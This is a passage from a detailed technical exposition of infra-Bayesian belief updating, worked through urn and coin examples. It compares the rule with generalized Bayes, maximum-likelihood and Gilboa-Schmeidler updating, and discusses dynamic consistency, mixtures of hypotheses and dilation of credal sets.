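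| 1/2 | 2/3 | ((1/2, 3/8), 1/8) and ((1/2, 5/8), 0), with their mixtures | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| 1 | 3/4 | ((4/9, 5/9), 0) | 4/9 | 5/9 | 1/2 |

When yellow pays 0, the raw update adds nothing to any b, so the agent only has to compare the measures. Dividing by 7/12 gives (4/7, 3/7) for 30 red balls and (4/7, 5/7) for 50. The measure for 50 has at least as much weight on each colour, so the measure for 30 is always the worst case. The agent expects to earn nothing on yellow, so less weight on black and red means a lower expected payoff. The worst case is therefore the composition that made the news least likely, the reverse of maximum-likelihood updating. When yellow pays 1, less weight on black and red means more value secured on yellow, so the worst case is the composition that made the news most likely.

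In both of these games, the agent ends up with a single distribution, whereas generalized Bayes gives black a range of probabilities from 4/9 to 4/7. The infra-Bayesian agent uses one end or the other, depending on the payoff for yellow. For bets on black and red, the remaining distribution gives the same values as the whole set would, given what the plan pays on yellow, but the agent has not learned how many red balls are in the urn.

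When yellow pays 1/2, both corners remain, and which one is worse depends on the option. Leaving out its payoff on black, an option that pays r on red gets 3r/8 + 1/8 under the first a-measure and 5r/8 under the second. If r is above 1/2, the first is lower, so the agent's worst case is an urn with few red balls. If r is below 1/2, the option pays more on yellow than on red, so the worst case is an urn with many red balls.

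No credal set can express this belief. Under any probability distribution over black and red, a payment of 1/2 on both colours is worth 1/2, so it is worth 1/2 under every credal set too. Under the updated belief it is worth 9/16. A single distribution cannot reproduce the agent's choices either. A distribution under which black and red are equally likely would give the right values for the two bets, but it would make the agent indifferent between either bet and the payment of 1/2. Before the news, the agent preferred a plan that pays 1/2 on every colour, which was worth 1/2, to either bet, which was worth 11/24. With the two a-measures, it still prefers the payment, which is worth 9/16, to either bet, which is worth 1/2.

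After the update, h gives an option's position on a scale from 0, for losing everything on E, to 1, for winning everything on E, with g fixed outside E. It is not an expected payoff, so a sure 1/2 can have a value of 9/16. The payment of 1/2 removes all the uncertainty from the plan, so the plan is worth 1/2 in advance. A plan that loses everything on black and red is worth 1/8, and one that wins everything there is worth 19/24. The payment therefore lies (1/2 − 1/8)/(19/24 − 1/8) = 9/16 of the way up the scale.

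For any y between 0 and 1, the relative probability is 7/12 + y/6, and the bets on black and red are worth

4/(7 + 2y) and (3 + 2y)/(7 + 2y).

These are equal at y = 1/2, the payoff at which the best plan before the draw also changes. The agent needs two a-measures for every y strictly between 0 and 1, so the updated belief is a credal set only at y = 0 and y = 1.

### The relative probability

With a single distribution p, the off-branch payoff cancels, so the relative probability is p(E) and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

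With a credal set, the relative probability always lies between the lowest and the highest probability that any member gives to E. To see this, write p(g) for the expected payoff outside E under p, so that

D = min [p(E) + p(g)] − min p(g).

Let p₁ be a member that attains the first minimum. Since p₁(g) is at least the second minimum, D is at least p₁(E). Let p₂ be a member that attains the second minimum. The first minimum is at most p₂(E) + p₂(g), so D is at most p₂(E).

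If g is 0, the relative probability is the lowest probability of E. If g is 1, it is the highest probability of E, which equals 1 minus the lowest probability that E does not occur. In the urn example these are 7/12 and 3/4, and a yellow payoff of 1/2 gives 2/3. Because the relative probability depends on what the agent would have earned if E had not occurred, Kosoy and Appel suggest reading it as a measure of how much the agent has at stake on E.

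The update fails if the relative probability is 0, because it divides by that number. Bayes' rule also fails for an event of probability zero, but with a set of distributions the relative probability can be 0 even when some of the distributions give the event positive probability. Suppose the agent also considers an urn that contains only yellow balls, as in the case that left Pires without a unique set of updated beliefs. If yellow pays 0, every plan earns 0 from that urn, so even a plan that pays 1 on both black and red has a worst case of 0. The relative probability is therefore 0, and the agent cannot update.

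If yellow pays 1, the raw update turns the all-yellow urn into ((0, 0), 1), because the plan is certain to earn 1 there. Subtracting 1/4 and dividing by 3/4 leaves this a-measure unchanged. It values every option at 1, so it never lowers the minimum, and the agent again values black at 4/9 and red at 5/9. The infra-Bayesian rule therefore allows some members to give E probability zero, as long as the agent still has something to gain on E in the worst case.

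### Observations that are only likely

So far the observation has ruled some colours out completely, but more often an observation is likely in some states and unlikely in others. Let L(s) be the probability of the observation in state s. The sharp event E is the special case where L is 1 inside E and 0 outside it. The off-branch payoff g(s) is now the plan's payoff in state s if the observation does not occur.

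One can reduce this case to the earlier one by counting "state s with the observation" and "state s without it" as separate outcomes. The event that the observation came is then sharp, and the same four steps apply. A plan that pays f if the observation comes and g if it does not has an expected payoff of L(s)f(s) + (1 − L(s))g(s) in state s. With this expression in place of "f on E, g outside", the rule becomes

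h_new(f) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

For each a-measure, the agent multiplies the weight of each state s by L(s) instead of deleting some weights, and adds m((1 − L)g) to b. The denominator is again the relative probability.

Suppose the agent learns about the ball from an observer with poor eyesight, who announces "not yellow" for every black or red ball and, by mistake, for one yellow ball in four. So L is 1 for black, 1 for red and 1/4 for yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent gets 1 when the observer recognises it, but bets on black or red and loses when the observer announces "not yellow".

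With 30 red balls, yellow has a weight of 5/12. A quarter of this, 5/48, stays in the measure, and the other 5/16 goes into b. With 50 red balls, yellow has a weight of 1/4, of which 1/16 stays and 3/16 goes into b. The smaller b is 3/16, so the agent subtracts this from both and divides by 13/16. The results, with the weights in the order black, red, yellow, are

((16/39, 12/39, 5/39), 6/39) and ((16/39, 20/39, 3/39), 0).

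In the worst case, the bet on black is worth 16/39 and the bet on red is worth 18/39. The agent bets on red, as it did with a reliable observer, but the margin is smaller.

If the observer announces "not yellow" for a yellow ball with probability q, the agent ranks the two bets as if the observer were reliable and yellow paid 1 − q. A yellow ball pays nothing when the observer makes this mistake, so yellow balls hedge a bet on red less well as q increases. At q = 1/2, both bets are worth 8/21, and for larger q the agent bets on black. At q = 1, the observer announces "not yellow" for every ball, so the relative probability is 1 and the update leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged.

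The version with L also solves a technical problem. Kosoy and Appel define h only for continuous payoffs, and when there are infinitely many states, a payoff that jumps at the edge of E may not be continuous. The sharp version still works when the set of states is finite, or when E is the event that an infinite history begins with a given finite sequence, because a jump at the edge of E does not make a payoff discontinuous in these cases. For other events, the agent can use a continuous L in place of a sharp boundary.

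### When the result is generalized Bayes

The infra-Bayesian rule and generalized Bayes coincide if all members of a credal set agree on two things: the probability of E and the expected payoff outside E. Let every member p have p(E) = q and p(g) = c. A plan that pays 0 on E is then worth c under every member, and one that pays 1 on E is worth q + c, so the relative probability is q. The update turns p into

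( p cut down to E, c − c ), with both parts divided by q.

The first part is p conditioned on E by Bayes' rule, and the second part, b, is 0. The new set therefore contains the Bayesian posterior of every old member, as under generalized Bayes.

The urn meets both conditions if the news is "not black". Every composition in C has 40 black balls, so this news always has probability 2/3, and the payoff on black always contributes a third of its value to the expected payoff. Under both rules, the updated probability of red ranges from 3/8 to 5/8. Here a plan pays the same amount for every black ball, but in larger problems payoffs may vary across the states outside E. The members of the set can then assign the same probability to E but give different expected payoffs outside it, as in Diffractor's coin game.

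If the members differ in either quantity, they still differ after the update, in total weight or in b. The generalized Bayes rule removes both kinds of difference by rescaling each member separately.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's fixed act

Kosoy has said that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published the correct update rule in 1993. On this view, their result is equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one, although they described beliefs as an ordering of options and used neither a-measures nor the function h. Kosoy and Appel mainly added the link to reinforcement learning. Kosoy is right about the formula, but whether the two rules lead to the same choices depends on where the payoff outside E comes from.

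As Pires explains, Gilboa and Schmeidler define an update rule for each choice of payoffs k outside E. Under the rule for k, the agent prefers f to f′ after E exactly if it preferred "f on E, k outside" to "f′ on E, k outside" before. They define a separate rule for each k because the earlier preference of an agent that goes by worst cases can depend on k, as it does in the urn games.

In the notation used here, this rule ranks options by h(f; k). The infra-Bayesian rule ranks them by h(f; g), since subtracting a constant from every value and dividing by a positive constant does not change their order. The two rankings are the same if k = g. For example, an agent using the 1993 rule with a yellow payoff of 1/2 would prefer a payment of 1/2 on black and red to either bet, as the infra-Bayesian agent does in the game where yellow pays 1/2.

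The 1993 rules cover a narrower class of beliefs than the infra-Bayesian formula. Gilboa and Schmeidler defined the fixed-act rules for non-additive probabilities, which give each event a number, but these numbers need not add up like ordinary probabilities. The infra-Bayesian formula applies to any credal set, including Cheng's three-outcome set, for which imagining the best prize outside E does not lead to maximum-likelihood updating.

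The corners of that set are the uniform distribution, an even split between the first and third outcomes, and an even split between the second and third. Let the agent learn that the third outcome has not occurred, when it would have paid 1. The infra-Bayesian update turns the corners into

((1/2, 1/2), 0), ((3/4, 0), 1/4) and ((0, 3/4), 1/4).

A bet on the first outcome is worth 1/2 under the first a-measure, 1 under the second and 1/4 under the third. Its worst-case value is therefore 1/4, compared with 1/2 under maximum likelihood.

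The more important difference is that an update rule in the 1993 sense must use the same k in both urn games. As Pires describes it, such a rule assigns a new ordering to each pair of an ordering and an event, so k cannot depend on the agent's plan or the options on offer. If k pays less than 1/2 on yellow, the agent bets on black in both games, and if k pays more than 1/2, the agent bets on red in both, so either way the agent breaks one of its plans.

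That leaves k = 1/2, where the agent is indifferent between the two bets and could follow its plan in each game. But if both games also offer 0.55 on black and red, the agent values this option at about 0.606 and each bet at 0.5. It takes the 0.55 in both games, although it planned to bet on black in one and on red in the other. No fixed payoff on yellow makes the agent keep both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff's consistent rules avoid this because they also depend on the plan or the available options.

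An agent that follows generalized Bayes in effect imagines a different payoff outside E for each option. The infra-Bayesian agent instead uses one payoff for all the options it compares, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent does, but takes that payoff from its own plan. In Diffractor's account, b contains the payoff the agent expects from its own behaviour on the other branches, so b would reflect any mistake it had committed to there. Aryal and colleagues set g equal to the function of whole histories that their agent uses to evaluate its policies.

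The formula permits any g, and Kosoy and Appel note that g = 0 gives the closest parallels to ordinary probability theory. An agent that always set g to 0 would value black at 4/7 and red at 3/7 in both urn games. It would then break its plan in the game where yellow pays 1, as an agent using generalized Bayes does. The match between the two formulas is therefore not enough to make the 1993 rule dynamically consistent. Its fixed act would have to change with the agent's plan, but the rule depends only on the ordering and the event.

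## What the update guarantees for plans, repeated updates and mixtures

An infra-Bayesian agent that takes g from its own plan keeps that plan. The proof takes one line. Multiply both sides of the update formula by the relative probability D and move the subtracted term to the other side:

h(f; g) = h(0; g) + D × h_new(f).

The left side is the value, before the news, of a plan that pays f on E and g outside it. On the right, h(0; g) and D depend on the event and on g, but not on f. So if two plans pay the same outside E, and one pays f and the other f′ on E, then

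h(f; g) − h(f′; g) = D × [h_new(f) − h_new(f′)].

If D is above zero, both differences have the same sign, so the plan that was better before the news is still better after it, and plans that tied still tie. For a single distribution, D is p(E), and this is the equation that makes a Bayesian agent dynamically consistent. In the Bayesian case g cancels, while here it stays inside D and h_new.

The equation holds for every pair of options on E, including those the agent never planned to take. Hanany and Klibanoff's consistent rules return ordinary sets of distributions and guarantee consistency only for the plan the agent chose.

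Kosoy and Appel prove a version for an agent that acts many times. The agent's observations depend on its actions, so a hypothesis assigns a set of a-measures to each policy. If the agent's behavior is fixed everywhere except after a given history of actions and observations, the advance value of the whole policy is again a constant plus a positive multiple of the updated value of its continuation after that history. Neither the constant nor the multiple depends on the continuation. So if the agent would prefer a different continuation on reaching that history, the policy with that change is also better as judged from the start.

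### When the relative probability is zero

If D is zero, then h(1; g) equals h(0; g). Raising payoffs never lowers a worst case, so every option between "0 throughout E" and "1 throughout E" has the same advance value as both. The agent cannot update, but it has no preference among its plans that an update could reverse. Kosoy and Appel show that D is zero exactly when, after the raw update and the removal of redundant members, only one a-measure remains and it puts no weight on any outcome. They compare this case to conditioning on an event of probability zero.

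This problem arises more easily for an infra-Bayesian agent than for a Bayesian. A Bayesian runs into it only with events it was certain would not happen, but for an infra-Bayesian agent it is enough that one member of its set rules out E and gives a payoff of 0 outside E. The all-yellow urn blocked the update in this way in the game where yellow pays 0, although every urn in C gave the news a probability of at least 7/12. Before the news, the agent rates a bet on black, a bet on red and a payment of nothing as equally good, since each is worth 0 if the urn is all yellow. The consistency proof therefore does not require the agent to take the bet. The agent can avoid the problem by giving the all-yellow urn its own weight instead of pooling it with the others, as the section on weights below explains.

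### The coin game after heads

In the coin game, heads has probability 0.5 in both environments, so seeing heads is no evidence about which environment the agent is in. In Copy, the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up. In Reverse Heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" after heads, and 0.5 after tails whatever it says. The agent has four plans.

| Says after heads | Says after tails | Value in Copy | Value in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
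|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails", but after the coin lands heads, an agent that only conditions each environment rates the two answers equally.

Diffractor breaks the tie with the value stored from the branch that did not happen. By saying "tails" after tails, the agent would have earned 1 in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse Heads. That branch had probability 0.5, so it contributes 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. If the agent now says "heads", its total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. If it says "tails", its total is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as in advance, so the agent says "tails".

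To normalize, the agent subtracts 0.25 and divides by the relative probability, 0.5, which is the probability of heads because both environments agree on it. Copy becomes a weight of 1 on heads with b = 0.5, and Reverse Heads becomes a weight of 1 on heads with b = 0. This update therefore differs from ordinary conditioning only in b.

The two agents disagree more sharply if saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 in Reverse Heads instead of 0. Once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" earns at least 0.1 and saying "tails" may earn nothing, so the agent that conditions now strictly prefers "heads". In advance, always saying "tails" is still worth 0.5, while naming the side correctly is worth 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore says "tails", even though "heads" has the higher guaranteed payoff once the coin has landed heads.

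Asked why the agent should side with its earlier self, the theory's developers reply that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective and nothing forces an agent to derive today's beliefs from yesterday's. Their rule gives the beliefs a later self would need in order to act well by the earlier self's standards. They also have a practical reason for using those standards. Guarantees for learning algorithms usually bound regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what the best policy would have earned, as calculated from the starting point. An algorithm built to meet such a guarantee should keep that viewpoint throughout. The developers allow that an earlier self may have reason to trust the later self's reasoning over its own, for instance when the later self has had more time to compute. In that case they would not insist on the rule in this form.

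### A consistent agent can be stuck with a bad plan

The proof compares only plans that differ after a single observation. It guarantees that the best plan is still optimal after every update, but a worse plan can also be optimal after every update.

Suppose the agent has mistakenly settled on saying "heads" after tails. Diffractor points out that following the update still leads to a choice that the earlier self would endorse, given the mistake. The stored values are now 0 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. After heads, saying "heads" gives 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" gives 0 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent says "heads". It therefore says "heads" after either result, which is worth half as much as always saying "tails".

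On the tails branch, the agent now stores what "heads" after heads would have earned, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads. Switching its answer after tails from "heads" to "tails" would raise its total in Copy from 0.5 to 1, but its total in Reverse Heads, the worst case, would stay at 0.25. The agent cannot strictly gain by changing its answer on one branch alone, although changing both answers would double the plan's value.

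A slight change in the payoffs removes this tie, so the agent can no longer reach the best plan by breaking the tie in favour of "tails" and then also switching to "tails" on seeing heads. If Reverse Heads pays 0.4 instead of 0.5 for saying "tails" after tails, with everything else as in the original game, the worst-case values of the four plans, in the order of the table, become 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 and 0. Always saying "heads" is worth 0.25. Changing the answer only after heads lowers this to 0, and changing it only after tails lowers it to 0.2. So the agent strictly prefers to keep saying "heads" on both branches, even though the best plan is worth twice as much.

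A Bayesian agent cannot get stuck like this. With a single distribution, the branches contribute separate terms to a sum, so choosing the best action on each branch produces the best plan overall. When plans are judged by their worst case, the best action after heads depends on the action after tails.

If g describes a plan that the agent will not follow, the agent can end up with a worse plan, as the changed game also shows. The plan of naming the side correctly is now worth 0.2. After heads, the agent stores the payoff from saying "tails" after tails and finds that switching to "tails" would raise the plan's value to 0.5. After tails, it stores the payoff from saying "heads" after heads and finds that switching to "heads" would raise the value to 0.25. Each calculation is correct if the other branch stays as planned. But an agent that reasons this way on both branches says "tails" after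 heads and "heads" after tails, which is worth 0.

A single revision after an update always improves the plan as judged from the start, provided the agent would act on the other branches as g records. Kosoy and Appel's agent ranks whole policies in advance instead of building the best one branch by branch, and they prove that a best policy exists. They treat knowing one's entire policy on other histories as a theoretical ideal that real agents do not meet.

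### Several observations in a row

An agent rarely gets its news all at once. Suppose it learns that E₁ has occurred and later that E₂ has occurred as well, and that it uses the same g both times. Let D₁ and h₁ be the relative probability and the updated values from the first step, and D₂ and h₂ those from the second. Applying the consistency equation twice gives

h(f; g) = h(0; g on E₁ too) + D₁ × [h₁(0; g) + D₂ × h₂(f)].

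In the first term the plan pays 0 throughout E₁ and g elsewhere. In h₁(0; g) it pays 0 on E₂ and g on the rest of E₁. Neither payoff depends on f, so the advance value is a constant plus D₁D₂ times h₂(f). Updating on "both E₁ and E₂" at once gives an equation of the same form. Because every updated h gives 0 to a payoff of 0 and 1 to a payoff of 1, the two equations must match term by term. The two-step update therefore equals the one-step update, and relative probabilities multiply, as ordinary conditional probabilities do.

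Kovach's example with four outcomes, in which the order of the news changed a maximum-likelihood agent's conclusion, provides a check. The probabilities are (1/4, 1/4 − β, 1/4 + 2β, 1/4 − β), with β between 0 and 1/8. Suppose the agent's plan pays 1 on the third and fourth outcomes. If the agent learns at once that one of the first two outcomes has occurred, the relative probability is 1/2, and it values a bet on either of them at 1/2. If it first learns only that the fourth has not occurred, the relative probability is 7/8. If it then learns that the third has not occurred either, the relative probability of that second piece of news is 4/7. The product of 7/8 and 4/7 is again 1/2, and the agent again values each bet at 1/2.

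Both steps need the same g. Suppose an agent fills in a payoff of 1 for whatever its first piece of news rules out, and 0 for whatever its second rules out. If it hears "not the fourth" and then "not the third", it values a bet on the first outcome at 2/3. If it hears them in the opposite order, it values the bet at 1/2. The values differ because, by Kosoy and Appel's theorem, two updates with different functions, g and then g′, are equivalent to one update with a function that equals g outside E₁ and g′ on the part of E₁ outside E₂. Changing the function between updates therefore amounts to changing the plan, and here the plan depended on the order of the news. If the plan pays 1 on the fourth outcome and 0 on the third, one function can record both payoffs from the start, and the agent reaches 2/3 in either order.

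The theorem also covers observations that have only some probability in a given state, and their likelihoods multiply too. Suppose the observer with poor eyesight, who calls one yellow ball in four "not yellow", looks twice with independent errors, and a yellow ball pays 1 if he recognises it on either look. The likelihood that he calls a yellow ball "not yellow" both times is 1/16. After one announcement of "not yellow", the agent valued black at 16/39 and red at 18/39, or about 0.41 and 0.46. After two, it values them at 64/147 and 78/147, or about 0.44 and 0.53, most of the way to the 4/9 and 5/9 that a reliable observer would give.

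### Updating weights over hypotheses

A credal set expresses ignorance inside one hypothesis. An agent can also have several hypotheses, each with its own set, and give them ordinary prior weights. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and worst-case expectation hᵢ, the mixture values an option at

w₁h₁(f) + w₂h₂(f) + … ,

so the agent takes a separate worst case within each hypothesis and then averages. Kosoy and Appel prove an analogue of Bayes' theorem for such mixtures. Let Dᵢ be the relative probability of E under hypothesis i, with the same g for all of them. The consistency equation turns each hᵢ(f; g) − hᵢ(0; g) into Dᵢ times hypothesis i's own updated value for f. Putting this into the update formula for the mixture gives

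h_new(f) = [w₁D₁ × h₁,new(f) + w₂D₂ × h₂,new(f) + …] / [w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …].

So the agent can update each hypothesis separately, multiply its weight by its relative probability, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, Dᵢ is the probability of E under hypothesis i, and the procedure is Bayes' theorem.

A hypothesis with a relative probability of zero loses all its weight. This resolves the difficulty with the all-yellow urn. Suppose the agent treats that urn as a separate hypothesis with a weight of 1/100 and gives 99/100 to the set C. When it hears "not yellow", the agent discards the all-yellow urn and updates C as before, whatever yellow pays. Hypotheses under which the agent's actions make no difference, such as one in which a meteor is about to kill everyone, also lose all their weight, however large it was.

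But relative probabilities depend on g, and so do the new weights. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair and the other is complete ignorance, the set of all distributions over how the coin lands. The agent gives each a weight of 1/2, then sees heads. The table gives the result for different payoffs its plan would have earned on tails.

| Payoff on tails | Relative probability of heads, fair coin | Relative probability of heads, ignorance | New weight of ignorance |
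|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |

If the payoff on tails is 0, each hypothesis counts in proportion to its lower probability of heads, which is the smallest probability that any of its members gives. For complete ignorance this is 0, since the coin might always land tails. If the payoff on tails is 1, each hypothesis counts in proportion to its upper probability of heads, the largest that any member gives. For complete ignorance this is 1, since the coin might always land heads. Payoffs between 0 and 1 give intermediate weights.

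The weights affect the agent's next choice. Suppose that after heads it can either bet that the next toss will also land heads or take a sure 0.4. The bet is worth 1/2 under a fair coin and 0 under complete ignorance. If tails would have paid 0, only the fair coin remains, so the agent bets. If tails would have paid 1, the fair coin has weight 1/3, so the bet is worth only 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and the agent takes the 0.4. Both choices agree with the values of the plans before the first toss. When tails pays 0, planning to bet is worth 0.125 and planning to take the sure payment is worth 0.1. When tails pays 1, the values are 0.375 and 0.55.

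The new weight on a hypothesis reflects how much the agent's next choice can affect the worst case under that hypothesis, so it should not be read as a degree of belief. Suppose the agent's plan earns 3/4 whichever side comes up. By the table, seeing heads raises the weight of ignorance from 1/2 to 3/5, and by symmetry so does seeing tails. If the plan earns 1/4 either way, both results lower it to 1/3. A Bayesian's weights cannot behave like this, because the expected weight after an observation must equal the weight before it. The infra-Bayesian weights are useful for choosing. If the coin might always land tails and tails pays nothing, then under ignorance nothing the agent does after heads can improve the worst case, and the agent is right to base its choice on the fair coin. But if someone asked this agent how probable it now is that the coin is fair, the answer would depend on the agent's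 bets.

### When the weights are unknown too

Sometimes the agent has several hypotheses and no weights to put on them, or only a range of weights. Proposition 39 in *lbit proofs 6 propositions 39 47*, a set of infra-Bayesian proofs, extends the rule to this case. For each admissible set of weights, the agent adds up the terms

wᵢ × [Dᵢ × hᵢ,new(f) + hᵢ(0; g)],

takes the smallest total, and then normalizes as usual. The off-branch values hᵢ(0; g) cancelled when the weights were known. Now they stay, because they sit inside the minimum and differ from one hypothesis to another.

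In the urn example, let the two hypotheses be "30 balls are red" and "50 balls are red". If the agent knows nothing about their weights, the possible mixtures are exactly the members of C, and the formula reproduces the update on C. In the game where yellow pays 1, the off-branch values are 5/12 for 30 red balls and 1/4 for 50. If the agent instead gives each hypothesis a weight of 1/2, learning "not yellow" multiplies the weights by 7/12 and 3/4. After normalization, the hypothesis of 50 red balls has weight 9/16, as it would for any Bayesian, and the payoff on yellow no longer matters.

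Updating without weights can make learning impossible, again depending on g. For bets on events, setting g to 0 gives the Geometric rule, which divides the lower probability of "A and E" by the lower probability of E. Setting g to 1 gives Dempster's rule, the Dempster–Shafer conditioning that matched maximum likelihood on the urn. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares both rules with generalized Bayes and finds that generalized Bayes and the Geometric rule cannot update without prior information, however strong the data.

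Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 9/10 (type A) or 1/10 (type B), and the agent has no prior weights for the two types. After seeing heads, it is offered a bet that pays 1 if the coin is type A and 0 otherwise. If tails would have paid 0, the bet is worth 0, because in the worst case the coin is type B. The same is true after a hundred heads in a row if every other sequence would have paid 0, so the agent would still prefer any sure payment, however small, to the bet. If tails would have paid 1, the bet is worth 8/9 after one head, and it is worth 80/81 after two heads if every other pair of tosses would have paid 1. An agent with prior weights learns from the tosses whatever the other outcomes would have paid. Starting from equal weights, it gives A a weight of 9/10 after one head, and if it starts out strongly favouring B, it only needs more heads to favour A.

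## Dilation, or evidence that widens the set

Evidence can fail to inform an agent that has no prior weights, and it can also make the agent's probabilities less precise. In some experiments every possible result makes them less precise, so the agent knows beforehand that it will end up less sure. Statisticians call this dilation.

Suppose Y is a fair coin and the agent knows nothing about the bias of a second coin, X. Someone tosses both coins independently, out of the agent's sight, and tells the agent only whether they landed on the same side ("match") or on different sides ("differ"). Let t be the probability that X lands heads. The agent's credal set has one member for each t from 0 to 1, and under every member Y lands heads with probability 1/2.

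The coins both land heads with probability t/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − t)/2, so "match" has probability 1/2 whatever t is. If the answer is "match", the probability that Y landed heads is t/2 divided by 1/2, which is t. If the answer is "differ", it is 1 − t. Generalized Bayes conditions every member of the set, so either answer widens the probability that Y landed heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. Maximum-likelihood updating and Kovach's thresholds give the same interval because every member gave the answer the same probability.

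Pedersen and Wheeler give the general definition in *Demystifying Dilation* (2014). A set of possible answers, exactly one of which is true, dilates a claim E if learning any one of them would lower the lowest probability of E and raise the highest. Learning whether the ball in the urn is yellow does not dilate any claim in this sense. The probability of black, for instance, moves from 1/3 to a range of 4/9 to 4/7 after "not yellow", and to 0 after "yellow". So an agent can break its plans without dilation.

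Dilation always puts an agent that uses generalized Bayes at risk of breaking a plan. Suppose the agent hears the answer and then chooses between a bet that pays 1 if Y landed heads and a sure 0.4. In advance the bet is worth 0.5, so the agent plans to bet regardless of the answer. After "match", the worst case is an X that always lands tails, and after "differ", it is an X that always lands heads. The bet is then worth 0 in both cases, so the agent takes the 0.4. It could have had 0.5 by betting before it heard the answer, so it would pay up to 0.1 not to hear it.

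The same argument works for any dilation with finitely many answers. There is always a sure payment that is lower than the worst-case probability of E before the news but higher than its worst-case probability after each answer. The agent prefers the bet on E to this payment before the news, but prefers the payment afterwards, whatever the answer.

The urn gives a milder case. Suppose the agent already knows that the ball is not black, which leaves red with a probability between 3/8 and 5/8. Someone then tosses a fair coin and announces either that the result is "heads and red" or "tails and yellow", or that it is one of the other two combinations. Either announcement widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to the range from 3/8 to 5/8. The worst-case value of a bet on heads falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so the agent still takes the 0.4 instead.

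### When an experiment dilates a claim

Seidenfeld and Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Their results, which Pedersen and Wheeler restate with proofs, relate it to correlation. Under a single distribution p, the ratio

p(E and H) / [p(E) × p(H)]

is 1 if E and H are independent, above 1 if H makes E more likely, and below 1 if H makes E less likely. It also equals p(E | H) divided by p(E).

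By the first theorem, if the answers dilate E, then E and H are negatively correlated under any member that attains the lowest probability of E given H, and positively correlated under any member that attains the highest. The proof uses only the definition. If p attains the lowest value, then dilation puts p(E | H) below the lowest prior probability of E in the set, and so below p(E). The argument for the highest value is the same with the inequalities reversed.

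The second theorem gives a sufficient condition for dilation. The answers dilate E if, for every answer H, E and H are negatively correlated under some member that gives E its lowest initial probability and positively correlated under some member that gives E its highest. Conditioning on H then lowers the first member's probability for E below the old minimum and raises the second member's above the old maximum.

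If the set is closed and convex, dilation also requires that some member make E and H independent. E and H are negatively correlated under one member and positively correlated under another. The straight line between these two members lies inside the set, so the correlation passes through zero somewhere along it. Seidenfeld and Wasserman call the collection of all distributions that make E and H independent the surface of independence, so in their terms this surface must intersect the credal set.

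For "Y landed heads" and "match", the ratio is 2t, which is below 1 when X favours tails, above 1 when X favours heads, and equal to 1 only when X is fair. Every member gives "Y landed heads" an initial probability of 1/2, so each attains both the lowest and highest values, and the sufficient condition holds. The agent can avoid dilation only if it knows that X is fair or knows which way X leans. For example, if t lies between 0.6 and 0.9, "match" raises the probability that Y landed heads to between 0.6 and 0.9, and "differ" lowers it to between 0.1 and 0.4.

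The theorems leave a gap between the necessary and the sufficient conditions. To close it, Pedersen and Wheeler proposed that the answers dilate E exactly when, for every H, all members close to the lowest conditional probability have a negative correlation and all members close to the highest have a positive one. In *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, Nielsen and Stewart (2021) dispute some of Pedersen and Wheeler's characterizations.

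A set with three corners shows how this one can fail. Each corner gives H a probability of 1/2.

| Corner | E given H | E given not-H | E beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The lowest probability of E given H is 0.4, at the first corner, where H lowers it from 0.5. The highest is 0.6, at the second corner, where H raises it from 0.5. Given not-H, the lowest is 0.1, at the third corner, and the highest is 0.6, at the first, and the correlations again have the required signs. But there is no dilation, because learning H raises the lower end of E's range, which goes from 0.3–0.5 to 0.4–0.6. The proposed condition depends on how each member's conditional probability differs from its own initial one, whereas dilation depends on how the range of the whole set changes. The 1993 theorems do not depend on this condition.

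Dilation widens the range of probabilities for particular claims, but need not make the set as a whole more divided. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* disputes the common remark that dilation is the opposite of the way shared evidence brings opinions together. In the coin example, the members with t = 0 and t = 1 disagree completely before the answer, since no pair of results is possible under both. After "match" they still disagree completely, because one is sure of two tails and the other of two heads. The answer has extended their disagreement about X to Y.

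### The dispute over the fair coin

I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent with a single distribution never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. After each possible answer, the agent can still choose the option it would have chosen without the information, so the option with the highest conditional expectation is at least as good given that answer. Averaged over the answers, deciding after looking is therefore at least as good as deciding without looking. Pedersen and Wheeler credit Levi and Seidenfeld with first observing dilation, in their reaction to Good's paper, and Good's 1974 reply with the first published record of it.

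Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out the conflict with Good's result. The averaging step fails for an agent that values bets by their worst case. In the coin example, the agent values the bet at 0 after "match" because X might always land tails, and at 0 after "differ" because X might always land heads. No single coin can do both, and under every member of the set the two conditional values, t and 1 − t, average to 1/2.

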